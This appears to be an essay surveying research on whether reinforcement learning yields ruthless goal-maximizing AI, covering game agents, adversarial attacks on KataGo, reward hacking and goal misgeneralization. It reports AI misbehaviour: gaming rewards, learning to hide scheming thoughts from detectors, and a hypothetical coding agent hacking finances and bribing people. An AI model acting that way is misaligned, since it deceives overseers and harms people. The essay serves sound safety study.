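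Byrnes doubted the example, citing a study in which chicks that had never met another animal behaved as if hidden objects still existed. He also denied that kindness could be a background assumption of this sort. People in every culture know they could be cruel, he argued, and they choose between kindness and cruelty according to what they want. The reader conceded the general point but still thought that early imitation might shape a person's drives.

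Culture clearly teaches people what counts as rude, whom to help and how to help them. Byrnes's reply is strongest on why people care about getting these things right. He thinks they absorb culture selectively, especially from those they admire, because innate drives make them want to. Silver's superlearner would have no such drive unless its builders gave it one. Users could reward it for following their customs, but that might teach it to follow them only when a user was watching.

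### Values from an imitative start

A system that begins with human text is a harder case for Byrnes. The commenter Victor Levoso suggested that a language model given more RL might still pursue human-like goals, because it started as an imitation of people. He also asked why a model couldn't learn by imitation whatever process people use to invent things, including their social instincts.

Byrnes answered by asking whether millions of language models, sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years, would build up science and technology as humanity did. He thinks current models would fail. A model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but it hasn't learned how Joe gets from one to the other in a way that would work for a subject nobody has invented. To succeed, the models would have to keep changing their own weights and have some way to select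 which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that the selection has to depend on an objective tied to results, or errors would pile up. He expects that, over the centuries, what the models learned from that objective would far outweigh what they had learned from people.

Another commenter thought developers could avoid this by continuing to train the model's character throughout. As an invented example, suppose each round of learning replaces 1% of whatever guides the model's behaviour. After 500 rounds, 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of the original human influence remains, or about 0.7%. But if a tenth of what each round adds is character training, the share that comes from human values never falls below 10%. The commenter added that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often reinforces those values. The commenter put the chance that a good character would survive at more than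 50%, but was less confident about superintelligence.

Nobody knows whether a tenth would be enough, or whether the character training would itself reward only the appearance of good character. But the proposal challenges Byrnes's claim that imitation and the pursuit of results are the only two options, because the system would pursue results guided by values it first acquired by imitation.

### Selection for trustworthiness

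One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* doubted that human kindness needs an exotic reward function. People choose partners and friends partly for sincerity, they are good at reading one another, and pretending takes effort, so evolution favoured people who really cared. Developers could apply similar pressure to AI with better tools, since they can record everything a system does, test it in staged situations and examine its internal workings.

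Byrnes replied that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works for a sincere one. It will be honest for as long as honesty serves its goals, so selection on behaviour is at best neutral between ruthless and sincere agents. He also doesn't think a pretence is hard to keep up, since people switch easily between talking about a character in a television series and talking about the actor.

He therefore has to explain why evolution produced sincere affection. He suggests that evolution had no way to build a direct drive for many grandchildren into the brain, and that people plan too poorly for ruthlessness to be very effective. Neither limit would apply to a superintelligence. He adds that developers write a reward function once and don't breed it over millions of generations. He estimates that evolution used roughly as much computation as a quadrillion training runs of GPT-5, based on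 an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

Byrnes acknowledges that his argument about copying assumes nobody can read the agent's thoughts. If overseers could do so reliably, they could tell a ruthless agent from a sincere one. He expects that tools for reading thoughts would find scheming, and that developers would then either retrain the system and get the same result or train it against the detector, which would teach it to hide its thoughts. The commenter expected the checks to improve along with the systems.

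### What one species can establish

If the brain is roughly the kind of learner Byrnes describes, humans show that such a learner can come to care about others, so RL and planning don't always lead to indifference. Byrnes doesn't claim that they do. He treats humans as "highly suggestive but not an airtight proof" that a safe design exists, because a caring agent might have to grow up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed, and developers could hardly reproduce those conditions.

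We can't tell from humans how often such learners turn out caring. People share nearly the same innate drives, so billions of them are closer to one example than to billions. Nearly all of them also grow up with a body, a long childhood and neighbours of similar strength, which makes it hard to tell which of these matters. Sociopaths from loving homes provide some variation and suggest that something innate matters, but they may differ in how they learn instead of in what they find rewarding. One commenter suggested looking at children with damage to particular parts of the brain, who would also provide variation.

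The human example is also less reassuring than it first appears. Commenters pointed to factory farming and atrocities in the Belgian Congo. Byrnes answered that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies isn't a ruthless sociopath, but he agreed that an AI with ordinary human callousness could still be cruel to people. Humans are, however, evidence against the idea that learning from experience produces unified goal maximizers. They plan, learn from reward and have built a civilization, yet few act from a single goal. This evidence has the same weakness, since it too comes from one design.

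A capable agent trained by reward without human text would be a second example. When a commenter asked what would change his mind, Byrnes said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model by RL from a random start, and the model wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a language model had so much RL that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language and it still wasn't ruthless. He said being confused is weaker than changing his mind, because he might find an explanation.

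## How the large game-playing agents behaved

The strongest agents that learned almost everything from reward have only played games. From 2017 to 2023, DeepMind, OpenAI and others trained RL agents on board games, video games and simulated worlds, and some became far better than any human player. The field has since turned mostly to language models, but these agents are still a natural test of whether large-scale RL produces anything like a unified reward maximizer.

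### AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and started it from random play. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end. To choose a move, it runs a search much like MuZero's, but with the game's actual rules instead of a learned model. It then plays one of the moves the search examined most.

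After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a

together with a small term that limits the size of the network's settings. Here z is the result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), v is the network's estimate of it, p_a is the probability the network gave to move a, and π_a is the share of the search that went to that move. Suppose the network estimated 0.2 in a position from which it went on to win. The first term is then 0.8², or 0.64, and it shrinks as the estimate rises towards 1. If the network gave a move 10% and the search spent 60% of its simulations on it, the second term pushes the 10% up towards 60%.

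The network learns from game results to estimate how good positions are. The search uses those estimates to find better moves, and the network learns to imitate the search. A win therefore doesn't directly strengthen the moves that led to it, whereas in a policy-gradient method it would.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and later played 100 games against it without losing. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also rediscovered the 12 openings most popular with human players and played each of them often during training. A good opening earns no reward by itself and helps only dozens of moves later. An agent with one distant goal thus came to pursue useful intermediate ones, which is a small example of what the instrumental convergence thesis describes.

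Of the agents in this section, AlphaZero comes closest to a unified goal maximizer, largely because its builders designed it to optimize. It chooses each move to maximize one number, the expected result of the game. This number has no discount for time, so a win in 80 moves counts as much as a win in ten. But AlphaZero considers only the current game, so it has no way to lose one game in order to do better in the next. Silver, Hubert and colleagues also trained a separate network for each game, so no single system had to weigh chess against Go. Omohundro thought that trade-offs of this kind would force a machine to adopt one utility function.

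### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a longer and more complex game than chess. Two teams of five heroes fight for about 45 minutes on a map that each team sees only in part, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy's base. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one network to control its five heroes and made about 20,000 decisions per game. The network learned by a policy-gradient method over ten months, mostly by playing against itself, and it did not search ahead when it played. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

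Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the agent to win, but a single reward at the end gives little clue as to which of 20,000 decisions mattered. They therefore wrote a detailed reward function from their own knowledge of the game. Some of its entries were:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 to every hero on the team |
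| Destroying a barracks | 6 to every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 to the hero |
| Dying | −1 to the hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 to the hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 to the hero |

The reward for a kill was −0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, which already earn a lot, and the negative reward lowers the total. The program also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's. It multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because powerful heroes collect rewards much faster late in the game. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes therefore earned 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3.

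A setting called team spirit, written τ (tau), determined how far the heroes shared their rewards. If ρ_i is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero received

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

Suppose one hero collects 1,000 gold, worth 6 points, and the other four collect nothing, so the average is 1.2. With τ at 0.3, the collector receives 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 4.56 points and each teammate receives 0.36. With τ at 1, all five receive 1.2, so no hero's reward depends on who picks up the gold. Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. They started low because a hero takes less time to learn to fight when its reward depends on its own actions.

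The researchers also lengthened the agent's horizon from 60 seconds to 840. They defined the horizon as H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds of game time between decisions and γ is the discount. A win 45 minutes away counts for practically nothing with a 60-second horizon, and for about 4% of its full value with an 840-second one. When the researchers continued training an already trained agent with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest horizons they tried, which were six to twelve minutes.

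OpenAI Five's designers set how far ahead it looked and how selfish each hero was, and they changed both during training. The agent adapted each time. It had no means of protecting its earlier goals, so its adapting is weak evidence about whether a more capable system would try to protect its goals.

The agent could learn without the shaped reward, but much more slowly. In a small experiment, the researchers rewarded only winning and losing and set the horizon to one hour. The agent still learned to beat a hand-coded program consistently. It seemed weak early in each game and better at coordinating fights near the end.

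It is hard to tell from watching OpenAI Five play whether it pursued winning, pursued its shaped reward or followed a large set of useful habits. Berner and colleagues note that when a hero attacks a tower, the agent may have planned to bring the tower down, or it may simply be dealing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. They attached small networks to the agent's memory and trained them to predict events such as whether a hero would soon help to destroy a given building. In the first game against OG, the predictions for several buildings correctly left out heroes who were busy elsewhere on the map. So the agent's memory contained information about its future actions minutes in advance. This suggests planning, but a predictable habit would also leave such information, and the predictors don't show that the agent used it to choose its actions.

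The researchers then opened the agent to the public for four days, partly to find out whether creative opponents could exploit it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that counted as wins because people abandoned them. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or about 99%, and 29 teams won the other 42. Its skill therefore held up against a wide range of human play. However, this version of Dota 2 allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts made some decisions, such as which items to buy.

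### AlphaStar

AlphaStar, which DeepMind (2019) presented in October, plays StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained the network to imitate human players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. That alone made it better than 84% of human players.

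AlphaStar was then trained with RL, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no discount. The researchers didn't expect this reward to be enough. An agent that fights well on the ground will lose more games if it starts building aircraft clumsily, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to build and use them well. So in many training games, AlphaStar got extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, for example by building the same things in a similar order. Throughout training, it was also penalized when its choices differed from those of the imitation-trained network.

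Self-play has a further weakness in StarCraft, where strategy A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A. An agent that plays only its latest self can keep cycling through the same strategies. Vinyals and colleagues trained a league of agents instead. The main agents played themselves and earlier members of the league, and more often faced opponents that tended to beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players, and the final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. The agents played under anonymous accounts so, as the researchers acknowledge, these results don't show whether a person who met the same agent repeatedly could learn to exploit it.

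AlphaStar's horizon covered a whole game of about ten minutes, but it was trained to stay close to human play as well as to win. It is therefore better evidence about mixing imitation with RL than about learning from experience. For instance, AlphaStar could select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, but it did not seem to exploit this in practice, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to the human data. This gives some support to the commenter who told Byrnes that continued character training could preserve what a model had learned from people. But the habits AlphaStar kept were about how to play StarCraft, and it was trained towards human behaviour throughout.

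### XLand and AdA

Each agent so far had one game to win. In DeepMind's XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space, a single policy has to play across a vast number of worlds and multiplayer games. The agent receives its goal as part of its input. In one game the goal might be to stand next to a yellow ball, and in another to keep the ball away from an opponent. The same network plays both, and changing the goal in its input changes what it tries to do.

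*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that agents trained this way, without human demonstrations, did reasonably well across tasks they had never seen. They failed completely on only a small percentage of tasks, which people couldn't do either. A successor, AdA, also learned within a task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), researchers gave AdA and human players several attempts at each of 30 new, hand-designed tasks. With practice, AdA's scores rose about as steeply as people's, sometimes more steeply. More attempts improved its scores on over 80% of the tasks. AdA is therefore a working example of the policies with memory for which Turner's argument is weakest.

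These agents are strong evidence against the idea that broad ability from RL must come with one permanent goal. They match the agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem, which are skilled at many goals without being committed to any of them. One could still say that XLand agents have a single higher-level goal of doing whatever the input specifies. Silver and Sutton's user-set rewards allow a similar second interpretation. The two interpretations would predict different behavior if the agent could change its own goal input to something easier. XLand agents can't do this because the input isn't an object in their world.

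### How to beat a superhuman Go program

The third property of the optimizer picture is that the agent keeps its goal in unfamiliar situations. Attacks on KataGo, an open-source Go program, have tested this more thoroughly than any other work on a game-playing agent. KataGo trains in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any person.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, only to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. It followed the normal rules of Go, placing stones or passing.

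The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. To block this, the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring by surrounding it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

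The adversary is a weak Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. People can also use its method. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the game records and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

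KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won again with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested newer KataGo versions that had more of this practice, along with two other defences. One was to train KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The other was to replace the convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, in case the patches were causing the weakness.

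| Program | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Same network | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

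KataGo is already superhuman at 64 simulations, so every program in the table except the transformer was playing far above that level. The transformer reached top human level with 32,768 simulations. More search and practice both helped, since attackers had to use more computing power for fewer wins. But no defence stopped a freshly trained adversary, and most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. One adversary instead led the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason and then lose a group because of a rule against repeating a position. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations.

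Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness. An agent that mostly plays opponents with its own strengths and habits may never see the positions it misjudges. In theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but KataGo's training left a weakness that a novice can learn to avoid in a few minutes. KataGo can't inspect itself, so it doesn't test Omohundro's claim about self-improving machines. It does show that a very strong agent can have an obvious flaw for years. People had used KataGo since 2019, and nobody was known to have noticed the flaw.

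KataGo's judgement failed, but its goal appears to have stayed the same. It kept choosing moves that it rated as winning, and its ratings were badly wrong. The attacks are therefore poor evidence that strong RL agents have several competing goals, but good evidence that an agent built around one goal can pursue it disastrously in unfamiliar situations. Someone worried about AI takeover might be mildly comforted that such an agent could be beaten, but beating it this way requires a frozen copy to practise against. Wang and colleagues' second adversary trained for more than 2,200 GPU days against a program that wasn't learning from its defeats.

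More recent work supports this but doesn't settle whether the weakness is general. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the KataGo exploits among the flaws of AlphaZero-style training. It adds that another strong program, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train an adversary to find game situations that expose an agent's weaknesses.

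In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removes selected moves from agents that learned small poker games and other games by self-play. In one family of poker games, removing selected moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Further training didn't help the agents under attack. Unlike the KataGo adversary, this attacker can change the rules, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary play.

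### Different values for the same position

Another kind of test looks for contradictions in an agent's valuations and needs no opponent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine in the style of AlphaZero. The engine rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Chess is unsolved, so the correct rating for most positions is unknown, but some pairs of ratings must agree whatever the correct ratings are.

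If a player has only one legal move, for example, the position is worth the same to that player before and after the move. The same should hold after the move that the engine itself recommends. A mirrored board should have the same value as the original. When a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating or reflecting it should not change its value either, because pawns are the only pieces that move in a particular direction. The researchers ran the first three checks on 400,000 positions from a database of games and the rotation check on 200,000 artificial positions, each transformed in seven ways.

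The engine sometimes failed, and in some cases it gave opposite valuations to equivalent boards. AlphaZero's training makes this possible. Its predecessor learned Go from eight rotated and reflected versions of every position, but AlphaZero's training omitted these versions because the rules of chess aren't symmetrical in general. An agent trained without them has to learn separately that two equivalent arrangements of the same pieces are equally good.

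An agent that rates the same position as both winning and losing doesn't have a perfectly coherent ranking of outcomes, which the first property requires. But its estimates can contradict each other without its goals doing so, just as a surveyor who cares only about accuracy can get two different heights for the same building. As Bostrom argued about inconsistent probabilities, such flaws also do little harm until somebody finds a way to exploit them. Leela Chess Zero plays superhuman chess despite its contradictions, though the KataGo attacks suggest that somebody may find a way to exploit them.

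### Reward hacking in games

Reward hacking supports a different part of the optimizer picture, the claim that training can push an agent very hard towards a score and away from what its designers wanted. The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game on which OpenAI trained an RL agent in 2016. People play to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles hitting them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

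The case shows that a policy can score very well while behaving far from how its designers intended. It doesn't show that the agent was pursuing the score, because the agent may have found its strategy by luck, as the warehouse robot found the switch. The equivalent of disconnecting the switch here would be to stop the targets from giving points.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, maintains a long list of such cases. In one, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised its underside without any stacking. In another, a student evolved programs to play tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, where five in a row wins. One program played moves so far away that its opponent's program ran out of memory and crashed, so it won by default. An evolutionary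 algorithm, not RL, produced this program by selecting for wins, and the program had no concept of an opponent's memory.

The list is good evidence that optimization finds loopholes across many methods and tasks. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because people report the funny and alarming cases and seldom the hundreds of runs in which an agent simply learned the task. It also mixes agents that repeat a trick they found by luck with agents that might have figured one out.

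The large agents gave their designers less trouble of this kind, mainly because a win in chess or Go is exact and hard to fake. OpenAI Five's reward left more room for it, since a team could have put off winning to collect more gold, as the boat did with its targets. Subtracting the other team's reward and shrinking late rewards both made delay less attractive, and the agent pressed its advantage when it was well ahead. Silver and Sutton's agents would work with rewards such as exam results and heart rates. These are much more like the boat's targets than a win at chess, because they can improve without the intended goal being met.

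### Why a closed game cannot reveal outside goals

AlphaZero's inputs describe a board and its only outputs are moves, so anything it might value beyond the board could never affect its play. Suppose one move has an expected result of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the program also values the present state of the outside world at 100. No move changes that state, so the totals are 100.6 and 100.4, and the program still picks the first move. A program that valued only chess would therefore play the same games as one that also valued human welfare, and no amount of observation would distinguish them.

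For the same reason, the fact that AlphaZero never resisted being switched off is no more informative than the same fact about a calculator. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, AlphaZero cannot represent a plug, so even a search over millions of positions will never produce a plan that involves one.

Some of these agents gathered resources in their games, but the evidence is hard to interpret. OpenAI Five collected gold, but its reward function rewarded it for doing so. AlphaStar built up an economy, but so had the human players it imitated. AlphaZero's openings are clearer evidence because it learned them from game results alone, though they show only that an agent can find intermediate goals inside the world it was trained in. Whether a more general agent would also treat its own hardware or its owners' money as resources depends on whether it understands them and can affect them, and these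 agents could do neither.

A game is no longer closed when the player can act on things outside it. In the board-game task of *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward gaming, an AI agent has to win at chess or Go from a favourable position against Stockfish or KataGo, which the task presents as another model's agent. The agent has an hour and up to six resets. Besides making moves, it can take notes, open files and call outside services, but it can't run shell commands or browse the web. The task doesn't explicitly forbid help from a chess engine. If the agent finds the position too hard, it has options that AlphaZero never had, and its choice can show something about what it will do to win.

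However, agents that use such tools are generally built on language models, which are trained on human text about chess engines, files and cheating before any RL begins. Their behaviour therefore can't show what learning from reward alone would produce.

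## Experiments that separate the trained reward from the learned goal

In chess, winning and earning reward always go together, so AlphaZero's games can't show which of the two it would pursue if it had to choose. Researchers can separate two goals in simpler games by training an agent where both earn the same reward, then testing it where they lead to different places. If the agent still acts skilfully but pursues the goal its designers didn't intend, this is goal misgeneralization. If it acts incompetently, its skills didn't carry over to the test, and researchers learn little about its goal.

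### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known tests of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent reached it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

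In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. The agent's average score hardly changed, so it probably got its coins by running into them by chance. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it may not have ignored coins entirely.

In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random spots within a larger region around the corner, and these agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large. In another version, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It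 chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training gave it no reason to prefer the line, since going to yellow things and going to diagonal lines had earned the same reward.

In the third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because keys come along more often than rewards do. Bostrom's agents gather resources because resources serve their goals, but this agent kept gathering keys it had no use for.

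The CoinRun agent also had a critic, trained alongside its policy, which gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but in all 114 cases the agent went through and kept moving right. So although both parts were trained on one task with one reward, the policy had learned roughly "move right", the critic had learned "be at the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin". An agent that planned with this critic, as MuZero plans with its value function, would presumably have stopped at the wall.

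### Following a bad guide

One agent that Shah and colleagues describe could observe its past rewards. In a three-dimensional world, it had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It earned reward for each correct sphere and lost some for each wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the correct order often accompanied it. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

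The researchers then replaced the bot with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck, which would usually have lowered its score much less. Another team had built the agent to study how agents learn from one another, not to make it fail, so the case is better evidence than CoinRun that goal misgeneralization can arise unplanned.

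In another case the agent never stopped learning. It earned a point for each tree it chopped on a small grid, and the trees grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping more trees always increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, it never recovered. This limits Silver and Sutton's argument that an agent that keeps learning can correct its mistakes, because it can do so only while the mistakes are reversible.

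A longer run can also change an agent's circumstances. In a third game, apples earned reward, monsters reduced it, and shields destroyed monsters. Agents that trained in episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters nearby, so they learned to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Silver and Sutton's agents would run for months or years, and their circumstances could also change from those they trained in.

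The problem can also occur outside RL, when a language model learns the wrong task from examples that fit several tasks. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknown values. In each example, the model asked the user for the unknowns before it answered. When then told to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question.

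### Evidence against reward seeking, and its limits

These results support Turner's claim that training on reward does not necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward. An agent that used its observed rewards to decide what to do would have stopped following the bad guide after a few penalties.

CoinRun is weaker evidence against reward seeking than it looks, because an agent that wanted reward and had learned that reward comes from the end of the level would also have run past the coin. The CoinRun agent had no memory, so it couldn't notice within an episode that the reward it expected had failed to arrive. The guide-following agent could notice, but its guide had always been right during training, so training had given it little reason to treat a penalty as a sign that the guide was wrong. AdA, which had much broader training, does use early results to improve later ones. So RL doesn't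 automatically produce reward seeking, but broader training might still encourage it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that reward tampering can be a kind of goal misgeneralization, since "receive the reward signal" fits the training as well as the intended goal does. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding agent that learns to make people click the button that accepts its code. At first the best way to do that is to write useful code, but later the agent hacks into financial systems and bribes people to click. None of the agents in these experiments could tamper with its reward, so we can't tell from them how often training would produce this goal rather than a harmless one.

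The results also give some support to the optimizer picture's third property, that a goal holds in unfamiliar situations. The corner-seeking mouse kept the same destination in mazes it had never seen and found its way there. But simpler habits might produce much of this behaviour. The habit "keep moving right and jump over obstacles" explains what the CoinRun agent does without any representation of a goal. A habit of going up and right explains the mouse less fully, because the way to the corner often leads down or left first. Studies of what happens inside such a network can help determine whether it represents a goal.

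Shah and colleagues deliberately avoid the question of whether a system represents its goal internally, by counting it as having a goal if its behaviour succeeds at some task. Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish agents that were heading for some destination from agents that were following fixed responses to the square in front of them, using a statistical test of which explanation better fits an agent's path. The test put the probability that the agent was heading for a destination at 0.9999 for a path to the place where the goal used to be, and at about 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. However, the researchers generated those paths themselves on a small grid, and they say the calculation quickly becomes unworkable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that Langosco and colleagues never formally specified how low the reward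 has to be before a case counts as goal misgeneralization.

The experiments provide very little evidence about the other two properties. Each of these RL agents learned only one kind of task, so there was no range of tasks for one goal to unify. All except the tree-chopper learned in short episodes, so they had little future to plan for.

### How much variety is enough

The obvious remedy is to train the agent in situations where the two goals require different actions. This works in these games, sometimes with very little extra variety. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much variety is needed by changing the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from its substitute. They used their own versions of the corner maze and the keys-and-chests game, and added a maze in which the cheese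 usually sits on a dish.

| Test | Training that largely prevented the failure |
|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Coin moved in 2% of levels |
| CoinRun (Shah and colleagues) | Coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level |
| Apples and shields (Shah and colleagues) | Episodes of 100 steps instead of 25 |
| Cheese in the corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Cheese moved in about 10% of levels |
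| Cheese on a dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Cheese and dish apart in about 1% of levels |
| Keys and chests (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Keys plentiful in about 10% of levels |

The thresholds differ by a factor of ten between similar games, so a threshold found on one task can't safely be applied to another. The kind of variety also matters more than the amount. CoinRun's 100,000 levels differed in layout, monsters and obstacles, which taught the agent to get around but not to look for the coin. A designer has to know which features always occurred together in training, and Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can list them all in advance, giving the absence of a world war and of a pandemic as examples.

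Rare levels fail to correct the agent because they barely affect its average score. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and lies in the corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages about 0.99 points, compared with 1 for a mouse that always finds the cheese. Ordinary training can use only this 0.01 difference to correct the corner-seeking mouse. But in each of the remaining levels, that mouse scores 1 point below the best possible score, a shortfall called regret.

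Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used methods that search for the levels where the agent's regret is largest and train on those more often. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible will score close to the best possible on any mix of the available levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when the informative levels are rare enough.

In the corner maze, every version of the search prevented the failure when 1% of levels had moved cheese. The strongest version made small edits to difficult levels and was given the best possible score for each. It still worked well in all three games when only one level in 100,000 separated the two goals. But normally nobody knows the best possible score, so the program has to estimate it from the agent's past results. In keys and chests, agents rarely did well by luck when chests were scarce, so the program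 underestimated how much better the agent could have done. With these estimates, the editing method did worse than ordinary random training.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found another weakness. If the agent can't reduce its high regret on some levels, the search keeps returning to them, and the agent stops improving on other levels where it still could. The paper proposes a refined method that lets the agent keep learning.

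These remedies need the informative levels to be available for training, with a correct reward in each. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an approach that doesn't need the reward. Its agent kept learning in levels with a moved coin, received no reward information there, and went on to pursue the coin. But the agent still has to visit the new situation before its behavior there matters. Developers can move a coin much more easily than they can give an agent a realistic chance to seize power and then score what it does.

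Varied training, then, makes the learned goal match whatever earned reward across the training situations, but that doesn't mean the agent wants reward itself. An agent trained with coins in many places goes to coins. To find out whether it would still do so after coins stopped giving reward, researchers would have to separate coins from reward too.

### Goals from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined many more agents than the earlier studies had. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach objects of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained many of them further with a different object. They tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

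They asked whether each agent's choices fitted a single ranking. Each object gets a score s, and the chance that the agent prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

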